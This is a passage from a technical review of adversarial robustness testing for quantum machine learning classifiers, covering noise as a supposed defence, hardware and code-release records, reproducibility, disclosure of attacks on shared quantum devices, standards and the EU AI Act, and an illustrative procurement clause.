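The classical baseline is a bigger problem. In a separate simulation, a classical network of the same size and design scored 0.075 on this task, more than 500 times the 0.00014 implied by the main comparison. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference. If 0.075 is right, the classical network scored about eight times as high as the quantum processor, so the choice of baseline determines which of the two scored higher. The classical network also received images of 9 × 9 pixels, while the quantum circuit received 169 pixels of a sharper image.

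Their evidence that hardware noise caused the advantage has a similar flaw. They compare noiseless simulated scores of around 0.07 with the adversarially trained model's score of 0.33 on the processor.

### Does noise protect a classifier?

The theoretical argument for protection starts from depolarizing noise, which shrinks every average by the same factor. If each layer of the circuit loses a share ξ of the signal, l layers multiply ⟨Z⟩ by u = (1 − ξ)^l. Small changes in ⟨Z⟩ shrink by the same factor. Zhang and colleagues show that the sensitivity then changes by

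C = u(1 − z²)/(1 − u²z²),

where z is ⟨Z⟩ without noise, and that C is never greater than 1. Noise therefore always lowers the sensitivity and raises the robustness score. They compare the effect to a filter that blocks fine adversarial changes and lets the main features through. They also call it gradient masking, and say that too much noise would destroy the model's ability to classify clean data.

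The mathematics is correct for this noise model, but noise can raise the score without preventing any errors. The table shows the effects of a 1.7% loss in each of 40 layers, which would halve ⟨Z⟩ from 0.6 to 0.3.

| Quantity | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨Z⟩ | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Probability of the predicted label, p₁ | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Sensitivity to a small change | S | 0.35 S |
| Certified infidelity | 0.10 | 0.023 |
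| Label, with unlimited shots | Benign | Benign |
| Smallest input change that flips the label | Same | Same |

Halving ⟨Z⟩ doesn't change its sign, so the decision boundary stays where it was. The noise can't act as a filter either, because it shrinks the output from the main features and the change caused by the attack by the same factor.

With a limited number of shots, noise does change some labels, but at random. At ⟨Z⟩ = 0.06 and 1,024 shots, sampling error gives the wrong label about 3% of the time. If noise halves ⟨Z⟩ to 0.03, the error rate rises to about 17%. An attack that moves an input just across the boundary, to −0.06, will therefore fail more often on the noisy device, but clean inputs equally close to the boundary will also get the wrong label more often.

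Real noise isn't uniform. Decay from |1⟩ to |0⟩ pushes ⟨Z⟩ towards +1, which makes inputs in one class harder to attack and those in the other easier. Zhang and colleagues remove this shift from their derivation by assuming that the circuit mixes the qubits' states thoroughly enough to average it out. That assumption is hard to justify for errors in the last layers before measurement. Reporting the attack success rate separately for each class would reveal such a shift.

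Noise could still protect against an attacker who can use only the noisy device and has a limited number of shots, because it makes gradients harder to measure. This protection would be more realistic for circuits too large to simulate, although more shots or a gradient-free attack could overcome it.

Noise during training could also make a model more robust, because it changes which angles the optimizer settles on and may place the decision boundary further from the data. To test this, researchers could train one model with noise and one without, then attack both in exact simulation. If it still takes larger input changes to fool the model trained with noise, the training noise has made the model itself more robust.

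### A minimum hardware record

A useful record describes the conditions of each run and includes enough data to separate the model's effects from the chip's.

| Part of the record | Minimum entry |
|---|---|
| Device and time | Provider, device name, job identifiers, and times of submission and execution |
| Physical qubits | The qubits used for every circuit, including the output qubit |
| Compiled circuit | The circuit that ran, the compiler's version, settings and seed, and the number of two-qubit gates |
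| Calibration | Gate errors, both readout errors, T₁ and T₂ for the qubits and connections used, with the time of each measurement |
| Shots | The number for each label and for each gradient |
| Error mitigation | Each method and its settings, with results before and after |
| Repeats | The number of runs and sessions, the spread between sessions, and the reason for leaving out any run |
| Raw data | The measured counts for every circuit |

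Clean and attacked versions of an input should run on the same qubits and in the same job, alternating if the service allows it. A reference circuit with a known answer, run at the start and end, can reveal drift in between. Hellstern and Maussner recommend repeating a measurement in at least two well-separated sessions and calculating the standard error from the session averages. They used IBM's free plan, so cost need not prevent small studies from doing this.

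Each hardware result also needs two controls in simulation. The first runs the trained circuit without noise on the same clean and attacked inputs. This shows which predicted labels the attack changes on its own.

The second control adds a noise model built from the recorded calibration data. A full density matrix for 20 qubits has about a trillion entries, but a simulator can avoid storing it by inserting errors at random and averaging over many runs, each of which needs only about a million amplitudes. If the results match the chip's, the recorded errors are probably enough to explain the difference from the noiseless result. If they don't, the mismatch may come from drift or from an error missing from the model.

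To test for protection, researchers should compare the smallest input change that flips each label in the three settings, using the same trained angles and enough shots to make the labels reliable. The attacks they try on the chip should include one built in the noiseless simulation, because the noise that hides the gradient does not affect it.

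## Releasing code, seeds and run records

A hardware record helps other researchers only if they can access it along with the code, the trained model and the attacked inputs. How much of this they need depends on the kind of check they want to make.

### Rerunning, reproducing and replicating

A rerun uses the original code, data and settings, and should give the same numbers. In a reproduction, another team writes its own code from the published description and checks whether it gets a similar result. A replication tests whether the finding holds on new data, another model or another device. Researchers use "reproduction" and "replication" inconsistently, so a report of either should state what changed from the original study.

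A rerun can reveal a wrong number in a table or a hidden random choice, but it repeats any bug in the code. A reproduction can reveal such a bug, as well as any setting missing from the description. A replication can fail even if the original result was correct, because the effect may depend on the data or the device.

Zhao (2026), in *On the Factors in Quantum Software Quality*, points out that the same quantum program can behave differently on another device or simulator, in another calibration period, or with other compiler settings or package versions. Researchers can hold all of these fixed in a simulation but not on hardware, because they can't return a chip to an earlier condition.

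| Check | What it needs | After recalibration | After the device's retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the analysis | Raw counts, analysis code | Possible | Possible |
| Rerun in simulation | Code, trained parameters, inputs, any noise model | Possible | Possible |
| Rerun on the device | Compiled circuits, inputs, access to the device | Only under new conditions | Impossible |
| Reproduction | A complete description | Possible in simulation; on the device, only under new conditions | Only in simulation |
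| Replication on another device | Trained parameters, inputs, the circuit before compilation | Possible | Possible |

Access can be an obstacle long before a quantum processor is retired. Outsiders can submit jobs to IBM's Fez processor, but they would need the cooperation of Ren and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues to use those groups' chips.

A hardware check is much more precise if it reuses the original attacked inputs. On Fez, Ajmal and colleagues' attack succeeded on 28% of 50 samples at one budget. If another team drew 50 new samples, its success rate could easily differ by up to 18 percentage points from sampling alone. With the same 50 inputs, the team could compare the two runs input by input, and any differences would come from shot noise or the device.

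### What a sufficient release contains

| Item | Why others need it |
|---|---|
| Code at a fixed commit (a saved version) | The public code may have changed since the experiment |
| Lock file, which lists the exact version of every software package | An update can change a default setting or an attack |
| Configurations and seeds | The split, training, attack and simulated shots can each involve random choices |
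| Split indices and fitted preprocessing | Others need the same rows and the same scaling |
| Trained parameters | Retraining may produce a different model |
| Circuits before and after compilation | The first version can move to another device; the second shows what ran |
| Raw measurement counts | Others can redo the error mitigation and the statistics |
| Attacked inputs, with the label predicted for each | Others can check the perturbation size and every claimed success |
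| Failed runs, with the reason for each | Leaving them out can change the success rate |

The trained parameters are especially valuable because they let others run a stronger attack on the original model years later. Retraining from the paper's description may not produce an equivalent model. For example, Ajmal and colleagues' two detectors had the same circuit and data but very different robustness.

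Model size is rarely a reason to withhold parameters. At eight bytes each, the 24 angles in one of those detectors take up 192 bytes, and the 7,200 parameters of West and colleagues' larger 200-layer model about 58 kB.

Records of failed runs can also reveal software faults. In the power-grid study, one HopSkipJump run on the gas-pipeline data stalled because the attack library kept repeating the same query. Islam and Shihavuddin stopped the run, added code that ends such searches and counts them, and reran the attack. Without that record, someone else might wait for the same run to finish or leave it out without saying so.

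### The QuantumGridBench release

Islam and Shihavuddin released their code, configurations and seeded pipelines as QuantumGridBench. Every number in their paper comes from a stored run file, or from a merged file that lists the runs behind it. Each run file records the configuration, the code commit and a hash of the lock file. Comparing these hashes shows whether two runs used the same package versions.

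The release leaves out the run files, so an outsider can regenerate a score but can't open the original run to find out why the new score differs. The later run files also contain the prediction for every row and the attacked inputs, which would be the most useful part for checking the attacks. The attacked inputs can be small. One attack on 500 rows of eight components produces about 16 kB of inputs at four bytes per value.

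The commit may not identify the code completely either. If a run used uncommitted changes, its record shows this, and later records also list the changed files but don't include the changes themselves.

Even with the code and seed fixed, XGBoost's average score changed by about 0.0012 when the number of processor threads varied between 1 and 24, likely because the thread count affects the order in which numbers are added, which changes the rounding. The effect is small compared with XGBoost's lead of about 0.03 over the QSVM, but someone expecting identical output could mistake it for a fault. The run files have included the thread count only since 16 August 2026.

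Run records should also state the numerical precision used. On the gas-pipeline data, the QSVM's usual single-precision calculation did not match an exact calculation within the researchers' own tolerance, so they scored the white-box attack on it in double precision. The single- and double-precision versions disagreed on at most one label in 500.

Regenerating the attacks from their seeds also helped the researchers themselves, since this is how they discovered HopSkipJump's unseeded start.

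### The code behind the SoK review

In *SoK*, Nowmi and colleagues link to a public repository containing their code, along with results for 5-layer and 10-layer circuits that did not fit in the paper. An outsider would need the code because the paper's description is incomplete. It gives the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and simulated noise rate, but not the value of the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. It describes the classical baseline only as having a "similar architecture" to the quantum model.

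The experimental settings also don't list the values of the three seeds or the rows in the smaller training sets used for the QUID and backdoor attacks. These details and the missing PGD step count and step size are the first things to look for in the repository. If the code specifies them, the experiments can be rerun, even though they can't be reproduced from the paper alone.

Result files could resolve a discrepancy between the paper's text and its table. According to the text, label smoothing, which makes training labels less absolute, raised the classical model's retention on MNIST from 0.51 to 0.59 after label flipping. In the table, those figures are for the Android malware data, and retention on MNIST rose from 0.50 to 0.51.

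Few outsiders would have the computing power to rerun the whole study by Nowmi and colleagues, who used a cluster of Nvidia H100 processors for noiseless simulations and a 72-node cluster for noisy ones. Even with these resources, they had to leave out most attacks on the 50-layer angle-encoded model. Saved parameters and predictions would let others check individual results on an ordinary computer.

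### VeriQR as shared verification software

Research groups can use VeriQR instead of writing their own verification code. *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* explains that VeriQR reads circuits in OpenQASM 2.0, a text format that lists the gates and their angles, and can simulate device noise. Users can run an exact check, based on the robustness radius, or a faster approximate check that uses only the certified lower bound and leaves some inputs undecided. VeriQR can also find adversarial examples, which researchers can save and use for training. According to the chapter, Zhang and colleagues used the software in their 20-qubit benchmark.

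Two groups that enter the same circuit, input states and noise should get the same result, whatever software they used for training. The noise needs as detailed a description as the circuit, because its effect depends on where in the circuit it acts.

Suppose a qubit enters with ⟨X⟩ = 0.6 and ⟨Z⟩ = 0.8, and the circuit is a single rotation that turns the input's ⟨X⟩ into the measured ⟨Z⟩. The circuit also has one error, a 10% chance that |1⟩ decays to |0⟩, placed either before or after the rotation.

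| Position of the error | Measured ⟨Z⟩ | Certified lower bound | Exact radius | Robust up to infidelity 0.12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.60 | 0.100 | 0.100 | No |
| Before the rotation | 0.57 | 0.089 | 0.100 | No |
| After the rotation | 0.64 | 0.116 | 0.136 | Yes |

Applying the decay before the rotation weakens ⟨X⟩ but leaves the decision boundary in place. Applying it after the rotation pushes every measured ⟨Z⟩ towards +1, which moves the boundary further from this input. The approximate check is inconclusive for all three cases at 0.12 because their lower bounds are all smaller.

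If a program adds its default noise at random positions, two runs with the same circuit, error type and error probability can give opposite results on robustness. The simplest solution is to save the complete noisy circuit, with the type, probability and position of every error. Saving only the seed is less reliable, because a later version of the program may generate different positions from the same seed.

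An adversarial example from the exact check is a quantum state, so the saved file should contain its density matrix and the qubit order.

### Independent tests of earlier results

Independent reproductions of quantum robustness results are hard to find. The closest examples changed the model, data or attack, so they test whether a finding holds under different conditions but don't verify the original numbers.

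*Adversarial Data Poisoning Attacks on Quantum Machine Learning in the NISQ Era* (2024) introduced QUID, an attack that relabels training samples according to distances between encoded states. The paper reported accuracy losses of up to 92%, after tests with and without simulated noise from an IBM processor. Nowmi and colleagues built their own version, which saves computation by comparing each sample with one representative state per class. The attack remained very damaging in this different setting when there was no noise.

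The finding that noise weakens QUID against amplitude-encoded models is less convincing. With half the labels poisoned, these models kept 52% to 78% of their accuracy under noise, much more than without it. But noise had reduced their accuracy to between 6% and 18% before any poisoning, so the attack had little left to remove. After poisoning, the malware models scored about 4%, the same as guessing among 23 classes, and the digit models scored 10% to 14%, compared with 10% for guessing. The attack's success rate, which measures how often it produced the intended wrong label, was higher with noise in four of the six settings.

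The program committee of the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy credited the review with "independent confirmation" of important results. That is fair for the general finding that several of these attacks work on other quantum models, but not for the original figures, because Nowmi and colleagues say they adapted the attacks to their own framework. For example, QTrojan's reported 100% success did not hold on their tasks with more classes.

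The second example is a noise defence similar to the one in *QUPID* (Ngo, Jeter and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a partitioned quantum neural network for detecting anomalies in smart grids. Islam and Shihavuddin tested the defence on their own VQC by adding random noise to the inputs during training and prediction. Under Square search, it raised the VQC's macro-F1 by 0.091, enough to pass the threshold they had set in advance. However, 0.064 of the gain came from a higher score without any attack. The defended model still scored 0.110 under attack, far below the 0.415 a detector would get by labelling every row "attack".

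This is good evidence that input noise alone did not protect that VQC. The test used a different network and attack from *QUPID*, so it is not a failed reproduction of that paper.

The power-grid study provides a clearer case of independent agreement, but for classical models. Islam and Shihavuddin cite Yin and colleagues, who found on the same data that shuffling rows instead of holding out whole events inflated a random forest's macro-F1 by 0.33. Islam and Shihavuddin estimated the inflation at 0.31 for LightGBM, compared with holding out whole files.

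### When to withhold attack details

A full release could also help an attacker. *SoK Paper*, by Kundu and Ghosh, describes growing interest in offering quantum machine learning as an online service. Some attacks work because customers share a device. Nowmi and colleagues describe how interference between qubits, called crosstalk, can reveal activity in another customer's circuit, and how altered control pulses can cause errors in it. Publishing working pulse settings for a named processor could therefore harm people who had no part in the research.

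Compiled circuits pose a different risk, because attackers can use them to recover a model's design and trained parameters. This hardly matters for a research model trained on public images of digits, but releasing the circuits of a company's intrusion detector would reveal the model and make white-box attacks possible.

There is little reason for secrecy about standard evasion attacks on research models. Wendlinger and Tscharke already offer a script and notebook that attack a quantum classifier, and general-purpose attack libraries are public. Islam and Shihavuddin state that they used published methods on public data and introduced no new offensive capability. Withholding attack settings in such a study would do little to hinder an attacker, but readers would be unable to judge whether the attack was strong enough.

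On ethics, Nowmi and colleagues write only "None". Their experiments ran in simulation, so they put no other customer's work at risk. A sentence or two explaining this would still have been useful, because the study includes backdoors and discusses attacks on shared devices.

Researchers who find a new attack on a shared processor could tell the provider first and publish the working pulse settings after a fix. In the meantime, they could release the victim circuit, raw counts, calibration data and analysis code, which would let others check the size of the effect. They could also publish a hash of the withheld files, so readers could later confirm that nobody changed them. A hash can't show that the attack works, so an independent laboratory would need access to the full files under a confidentiality agreement.

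That laboratory should run its test before the provider fixes or recalibrates the device. Otherwise, the delay that protects other customers could make it impossible to repeat the attack under the original conditions, leaving the raw counts as the main evidence.

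## Checklists, technical standards and procurement requirements

Publishing a full record of a robustness test is still mostly voluntary. Conferences, regulators and buyers could all require one, but they differ in who checks the record and what happens if it is missing.

| Tool | Who applies it, and when | Evidence | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author checklist | Researchers, while planning or writing | Their own answers | Usually nothing |
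| Conference form | Authors at submission; reviewers while judging the paper | An answer and a reason for each item | Rejection if the form is missing |
| Artifact review | Volunteers, usually after acceptance | Code and data that run | No badge, but the paper still appears |
| Technical standard | Developers or auditors, throughout a product's life | Documented tests | No valid claim to meet the standard |
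| EU AI Act | Suppliers before sale; authorities afterwards | Technical documentation | Fines, or removal from the market |
| Purchase contract | The buyer, before payment and during use | Whatever the contract names | Repair, refusal or cancellation |

### Research checklists and artifact review

Since 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS has required a checklist with every paper. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to questions about experimental settings, error bars, computing resources, code and data, and justify each answer. The organizers reject papers without the checklist but accept a justified "no". The questions have to suit every kind of study, so they are too general for robustness tests. An author who reports "PGD with ε = 0.1" could truthfully answer yes to the question about settings, but readers still wouldn't know the number of attack steps.

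In artifact review, volunteers try to run the authors' code. The Association for Computing Machinery, which runs many computing conferences, has separate badges for artifacts that are public, artifacts that work, and results that another team has obtained. That team may use the authors' code for the "Results Reproduced" badge, so a paper can earn it through a rerun, without anyone independently reimplementing the work.

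For a study on quantum hardware, the badge is informative only if it specifies whether the volunteers reran the analysis, the simulations or the circuits on the chip.

Neither tool has anything specific to quantum models, and the attack checklist by Carlini and colleagues also comes from classical machine learning. The seven-item list by Islam and Shihavuddin is the closest to a quantum checklist. It builds on Carlini's list and on a review that found data leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Its controls include holding out whole groups of rows and comparing attacks with random noise.

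All seven items apply equally to classical models. None covers encoding, shots, compilation or calibration, because the study ran in exact simulation. A hardware study would also need the device record. Some of the seven controls changed little on other datasets, so a conference that required all of them would sometimes require work that has little effect on the results.

The list has one advantage over a disclosure form because it requires authors to run a control as well as describe what they did. Islam and Shihavuddin read five earlier studies of classical detectors on the same power-grid data. In all five, every source file supplied both training and test rows, and the reported scores were between 0.89 and 0.94. The papers described their splits well enough for a later reader to notice the problem, but describing the splits had not prevented it.

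Nowmi and colleagues propose a design pipeline for quantum models that combines threat modelling, the choice of encoding, and robustness tests under noise. Developers could use it before they have any results, but like an author checklist, it depends on their willingness to follow it.

### Do checklists improve reporting?

There is encouraging but weak evidence from machine learning against the usual objection to checklists, which is that authors will tick the boxes and change nothing. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2021) reported that the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from less than half in 2018 to nearly three quarters in 2019. The conference introduced a checklist in 2019, but it also introduced a policy that encouraged authors to release code. Code sharing was probably rising anyway, and there was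 no control group.

Animal research offers better evidence on checklists. Hair, Macleod and Sena (2019) ran a randomized trial with 1,689 manuscripts at *PLOS ONE*, which asked half of the authors to submit a completed reporting checklist. No accepted paper in either group fully complied with the reporting guidelines.

A mandatory checklist at the *Nature* journals worked better than the one at *PLOS ONE*. The NPQIP Collaborative Group (2019) found that the share of animal studies reporting all four main safeguards against bias rose from zero to only about 16%, with almost no change in similar papers from other publishers. Editorial enforcement may explain the difference between the two checklists, although the two studies also measured success differently.

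None of these studies involved quantum research or tested whether results became more reliable, but they do suggest that someone has to check the checklist answers. Checking is easier if authors enter values instead of answering yes. For example, they could enter the number of PGD steps, the number of restarts and the name of the configuration file, and a program could compare these entries with the released code.

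Another objection is that these requirements would burden small groups. Islam is an independent researcher, and he and his co-author gave each of eight model families 50 tuning trials, so a careful comparison in simulation doesn't require a large laboratory. Running strong attacks on hardware, however, can be too expensive for a small group. Conferences could make the record compulsory but let authors explain which tests they couldn't afford, since writing down a step count takes almost no effort and an explained omission is more useful to readers than a blank.

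### A catalogue of threats to quantum models

A form can require a threat model, but the author still has to choose one. *Entangled Threats* (2025), by Debus, Wendlinger and colleagues, proposes an attack framework that can help with that choice. The team works at the research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, the consultancy d-fine, the quantum computer maker Alpine Quantum Technologies (AQT) and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The federal office also funded the project, but the framework is a research proposal, not an official requirement.

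One paper adapts the kill chain, a model from computer security that divides an attack into stages. Its version has five stages: reconnaissance, initial access, access to or manipulation of the model, persistence, and theft or damage. A table sorts eight techniques into these stages. For each technique, it lists the attacker's role and capabilities, what the attacker needs beforehand, which part of the system is at risk, and possible defences.

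The eight attack types are evasion, poisoning, backdoors, model stealing, privacy attacks, deliberate noise, tampering with measurements, and side-channel attacks. In a side-channel attack, an attacker infers the circuit from indirect signs such as power use, timing or interference between qubits. A model that passes an evasion test could still be vulnerable to the other seven.

An attack at one stage can also enable an attack at another. Researchers have demonstrated side-channel attacks on IBM hardware, and an attacker with enough access may be able to reconstruct a supplier's whole trained circuit and then run a white-box evasion attack. A supplier that wants to rely on a black-box test because its circuit is secret should therefore show that the circuit can't leak. Otherwise, it should pass a white-box test.

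Debus and colleagues also note that software can detect inserted gates by comparing a compiled circuit with the original, but customers can rely on this check only if they control the compilation themselves. If a cloud service compiles the circuit remotely, they may have to trust the provider.

The framework is too broad to serve as a complete threat model for evasion tests. It describes the attacker as an outsider or partial insider with query access, who either knows enough about the model or can query it repeatedly. This covers almost any attack from FGSM to HopSkipJump, so an evaluator still has to specify the perturbation budget, the distance metric, and exactly what information the attacker has.

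While sorting the literature, Debus and colleagues found that many papers had no formal threat model and often didn't discuss what access the attacker would need. They give no count, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

### AI standards that leave out quantum models

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current edition of its adversarial machine learning taxonomy, AI 100-2, in March 2025. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the model's life cycle at which they occur. Its terms for evasion and poisoning apply to quantum classifiers without change. But it is voluntary guidance with no pass mark, and it has no category for attacks through quantum hardware.

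The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. The first part, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (ISO, 2021), is an overview, and the second (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods, which can give a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The VeriQR software described in *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* gives similar results for quantum circuits, so a supplier could present them in much the same way.

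The third part, on statistical methods, is the most useful for attack tests, but ISO still lists it as under development. The circulated draft (ISO, 2025) is dated 8 December 2025, and ISO reports that voting closed on 28 April 2026.

Several of the draft's rules would suit quantum models well. Developers must set and justify a failure threshold before the assessment, which prevents them from choosing one that their model happens to meet. They must test each kind of perturbation separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. For a quantum classifier, that could mean testing device noise and adversarial changes separately and then together.

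The draft also recommends a new assessment when a model moves to different hardware or another technology stack, the set of software and hardware that runs it. Moving a trained circuit from a simulator to a chip would count. A re-evaluation must reproduce the original tests. On quantum hardware, that could only mean repeating the same procedure with the same inputs and recording the new conditions.

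The two-sentence section on adversarial robustness suggests measuring the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation, with methods such as FGSM and PGD. It doesn't call for reporting the number of steps or restarts, or for checking that the attack converged, so a supplier could use a one-step attack and still follow it. It also lists mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, as a way to create the perturbation, an odd choice that suggests the section needs more work.

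The draft's scope does not mention quantum models. Many researchers call VQCs quantum neural networks, so a supplier could reasonably apply the standard to them. Even read broadly, the standard would not cover a QSVM, which is not a neural network. Zhao finds a similar gap in ISO/IEC 25010, a general standard for software quality, and proposes a quality model with four additional factors for quantum software. The model specifies the execution conditions under which its metrics are meaningful. A threshold for a quantum classifier also needs to specify these conditions.

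The European standards body ETSI published a broader security baseline for AI in 2025 as TS 104 223 and later turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223. It sets out 13 principles, including security testing before release. Its wording is general enough to cover a deployed quantum classifier, but it excludes models that academics create only for research, which include most quantum classifiers in the literature.

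### Quantum standards that leave out robustness

Standards for quantum computing have the opposite gap. IEEE's *Standard for Quantum Computing Performance Metrics & Performance Benchmarking*, project P7131, would have covered hardware, software and comparisons with classical computers. *Benchmarking Quantum Computers* (2024) cited it as one of the field's main initiatives. IEEE withdrew the project that December after its authorization expired (IEEE, 2024), but a project page still describes it as active.

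An IEEE committee also recommended withdrawing P3185, a standard for hybrid quantum-classical computing, according to IEEE's September minutes (IEEE, 2025). A new IEEE project, the *Guide for General Application of Hybrid Quantum-Classical Computing Technology*, began in March 2026. Its stated scope covers planning, deployment and management but not adversarial tests. In July 2026, another group, P3329, was still working on the energy efficiency of quantum computers, according to IEEE.

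JTC 3, the joint quantum committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), had a working group on benchmarking by February 2026. The British Standards Institution (BSI) is taking comments on *Quantum technologies*, a proposed hardware standard. It would describe established tests such as randomized benchmarking, which runs random sequences of gates to estimate their average error. The standard could help robustness studies report their hardware better, but it wouldn't provide a way to test the classifier because it excludes tests of algorithms and end-user applications.

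In Europe, CEN-CENELEC (2025) announced its quantum committee's first publication, a technical report that divides a quantum computer into layers. Genorma, a website that tracks standards, lists an approved project on performance benchmarks for quantum computing applications. Of all these projects, it is the most suitable in scope for tests of quantum classifiers, although performance benchmarks don't necessarily include attacks.

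| Document | Status | Does it cover quantum classifiers? | What it offers for attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Published, voluntary | By general wording | Terms for attacks |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published | By general wording, if the model counts as a neural network | Formal proofs and counterexamples |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft | Same condition | Error rate at a fixed budget |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published | By general wording, once deployed | Security testing before release |
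| IEEE P7131 | Withdrawn | Not expressly; it covered quantum computers | None in its stated scope |
| Hardware benchmarking proposal | Proposed | No; it excludes applications | Device measurements only |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law | By general wording, for high-risk uses | A duty to resist attacks, with no set test |

A standard on quantum robustness may be premature. Lin (2026), who chairs the US national committee for JTC 3, advises in *The Global Quantum Standards Landscape in 2026*: "Standardize for business impact, not for the sake of standardization." The hardware proposal argues for starting now, but only with methods that quantum experts already treat as informal standards. Robustness tests have not reached that stage. Researchers still disagree about what gray-box access means and which distance to report.

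It is therefore too early for a standard pass mark, but not for a standard record of the distance, the attack settings and the device. Such a record wouldn't commit anyone to a particular circuit or score, and developers could add fields as the hardware changes. *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning* goes further and calls for shared metrics, benchmarks and certification pathways, but certification would need agreed tests first.

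### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines an AI system by what it does, such as inferring predictions or decisions from its inputs, rather than by its hardware. The definition therefore covers quantum classifiers, but Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out that Article 15(5) requires these systems to be resilient against attacks. It specifically mentions data poisoning and adversarial examples.

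Article 15(2) of the EU AI Act has the European Commission encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the Act does not specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum score. Suppliers of high-risk systems must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but they do not have to publish accuracy under PGD. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so a research paper that omits the number of attack steps faces no such penalty.

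The Act has another gap besides its exemption for research. The high-risk category includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply. According to the Act's introductory text, however, components used only for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A quantum detector that protects a power grid from intruders might therefore fall outside Article 15, even though a successful attack on it could have serious effects.

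The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them until December 2027.

Ilari, Tiribelli and Caruso (2026) have tried to adapt such rules to hybrid quantum AI. They found no security ethics framework for these systems, so they built one from sources that include the AI Act and guidance from NIST and ISO. It links technical safeguards to ethical principles at each stage of a system's life. Much of what it adds for quantum systems is cryptography, and they leave organizational measures such as audits for later work. They illustrate the framework with a hypothetical system for diagnosing rare diseases and acknowledge that it still needs testing in practice.

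### Robustness evidence as a condition of purchase

Buyers can demand evidence of adversarial robustness without waiting for a standard or a law. No published proposal appears to make such evidence a condition for buying quantum AI. Existing proposals concern either AI in general or other parts of quantum technology.

Two publications address the procurement of AI in general. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) draws lessons from US cybersecurity procurement on how federal contracts could enforce AI risk standards. It responded to an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so it is useful for understanding the mechanism but not the current rules. *Procurement of Secure AI* (Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger) is a practical guide for organizations that buy AI without detailed knowledge of its security problems.

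In contracts, the word "quantum" usually doesn't refer to quantum machine learning. *New executive order pushes agencies toward quantum-ready AI security* (2026), an opinion piece in Washington Technology, describes federal requirements for AI systems and uses "quantum-ready" to mean encryption that a future quantum computer can't break. A supplier could fully meet that requirement and still sell a classifier that fails under an FGSM attack.

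These encryption rules show how a technical demand can spread. Protiviti (2026), a consultancy, expects defence contractors to ask their suppliers for evidence of quantum-safe encryption through questionnaires, security assessments and contract terms, so many suppliers would face the questions before any regulation applied to them directly. Demand for robustness evidence could spread in the same way if a few large buyers asked for it. The hardware benchmarking proposal also lists better purchasing decisions as a benefit, but those decisions are about buying processors.

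### An illustrative acceptance clause

The clause below is an invented example. It assumes a four-qubit network intrusion detector like those of Ajmal and colleagues, with one rotation angle per feature.

> 1. **Threat model.** The attacker knows the whole model, including its trained angles, and may change each of the four input angles by up to 0.1 radians. The attacker cannot alter the training data, the compiler or the processor.
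> 2. **Attack record.** An independent tester attacks 500 malicious connections that the supplier has not seen. The tester runs PGD with 50 steps and five random starts, plus one gradient-free attack, both in exact simulation. For each connection, the tester keeps the version that the model scores as most benign, and saves all settings, seeds and inputs.
> 3. **Device conditions.** The tester runs the original and attacked inputs in the same job on the named processor and qubits, with 1,024 shots each. The tester saves the compiled circuits, calibration data and raw counts, and repeats the session at least a week later.
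> 4. **Threshold.** In both sessions, the detector must catch at least 416 of the 500 attacked connections and raise no more than 16 false alarms on 500 unaltered benign ones. After a failure, the supplier has 60 days to submit a new version for a test on new connections. After a second failure, the buyer may cancel.
> 5. **Retest trigger.** The supplier pays for a new test after retraining the model or changing the preprocessing, processor, qubits or compiler. A new test is also due if the average output of any of ten reference circuits, measured weekly with 10,000 shots, differs by more than 0.05 from its value at acceptance.

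The buyer wants the detector to catch at least 80% of attacked connections. The threshold is 416 out of 500 because a detector with a true rate of exactly 80% would reach it by luck less than 5% of the time. With only 50 connections, the detector would need to catch 45, or 90%, to give the same assurance, so a small test makes it harder for a good detector to pass. The limit of 16 false alarms is set the same way, for a maximum false alarm rate of 5%. Without that limit, a detector that labelled everything as malicious would pass.

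The weaker of Ajmal and colleagues' two detectors would clearly fail, since FGSM with half this budget already fooled it about half the time.

Hardware time depends mostly on where the tester builds the attacks. One hardware session needs 1,500 circuits, or about 1.5 million runs, and takes around five minutes at 5,000 runs per second. Running all the PGD attacks on the chip would take about a billion runs, or more than two days. The Fez experiment suggests that simulated attacks are a reasonable substitute for small circuits. For a circuit too large to simulate, the clause would need a different attack method and a larger budget.

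A mathematical guarantee could replace some of the attacks. Changing all four angles by 0.1 radians moves the encoded state by an infidelity of about 0.010. Under the certified bound, this change cannot flip the label if ⟨Z⟩ is at least 0.20 from zero in exact simulation. With 1,024 shots and the usual 5% margin for each input, the measured value must be at least about 0.28 from zero. Judging by the median distances in Ajmal and colleagues' two detectors, the simulated guarantee would cover more than half of the inputs for the stronger detector and fewer than half for the weaker one. The tester could then concentrate on the inputs without a guarantee.

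The retest limit has to allow for measurement error, or the supplier would pay for unnecessary tests. With 10,000 shots, the difference between two measurements of an unchanged circuit has a standard error of at most 0.014. At ten checks a week, a difference would exceed the 0.05 limit by chance only about once in five years. A limit of 0.02 would cause a false alarm in most weeks.

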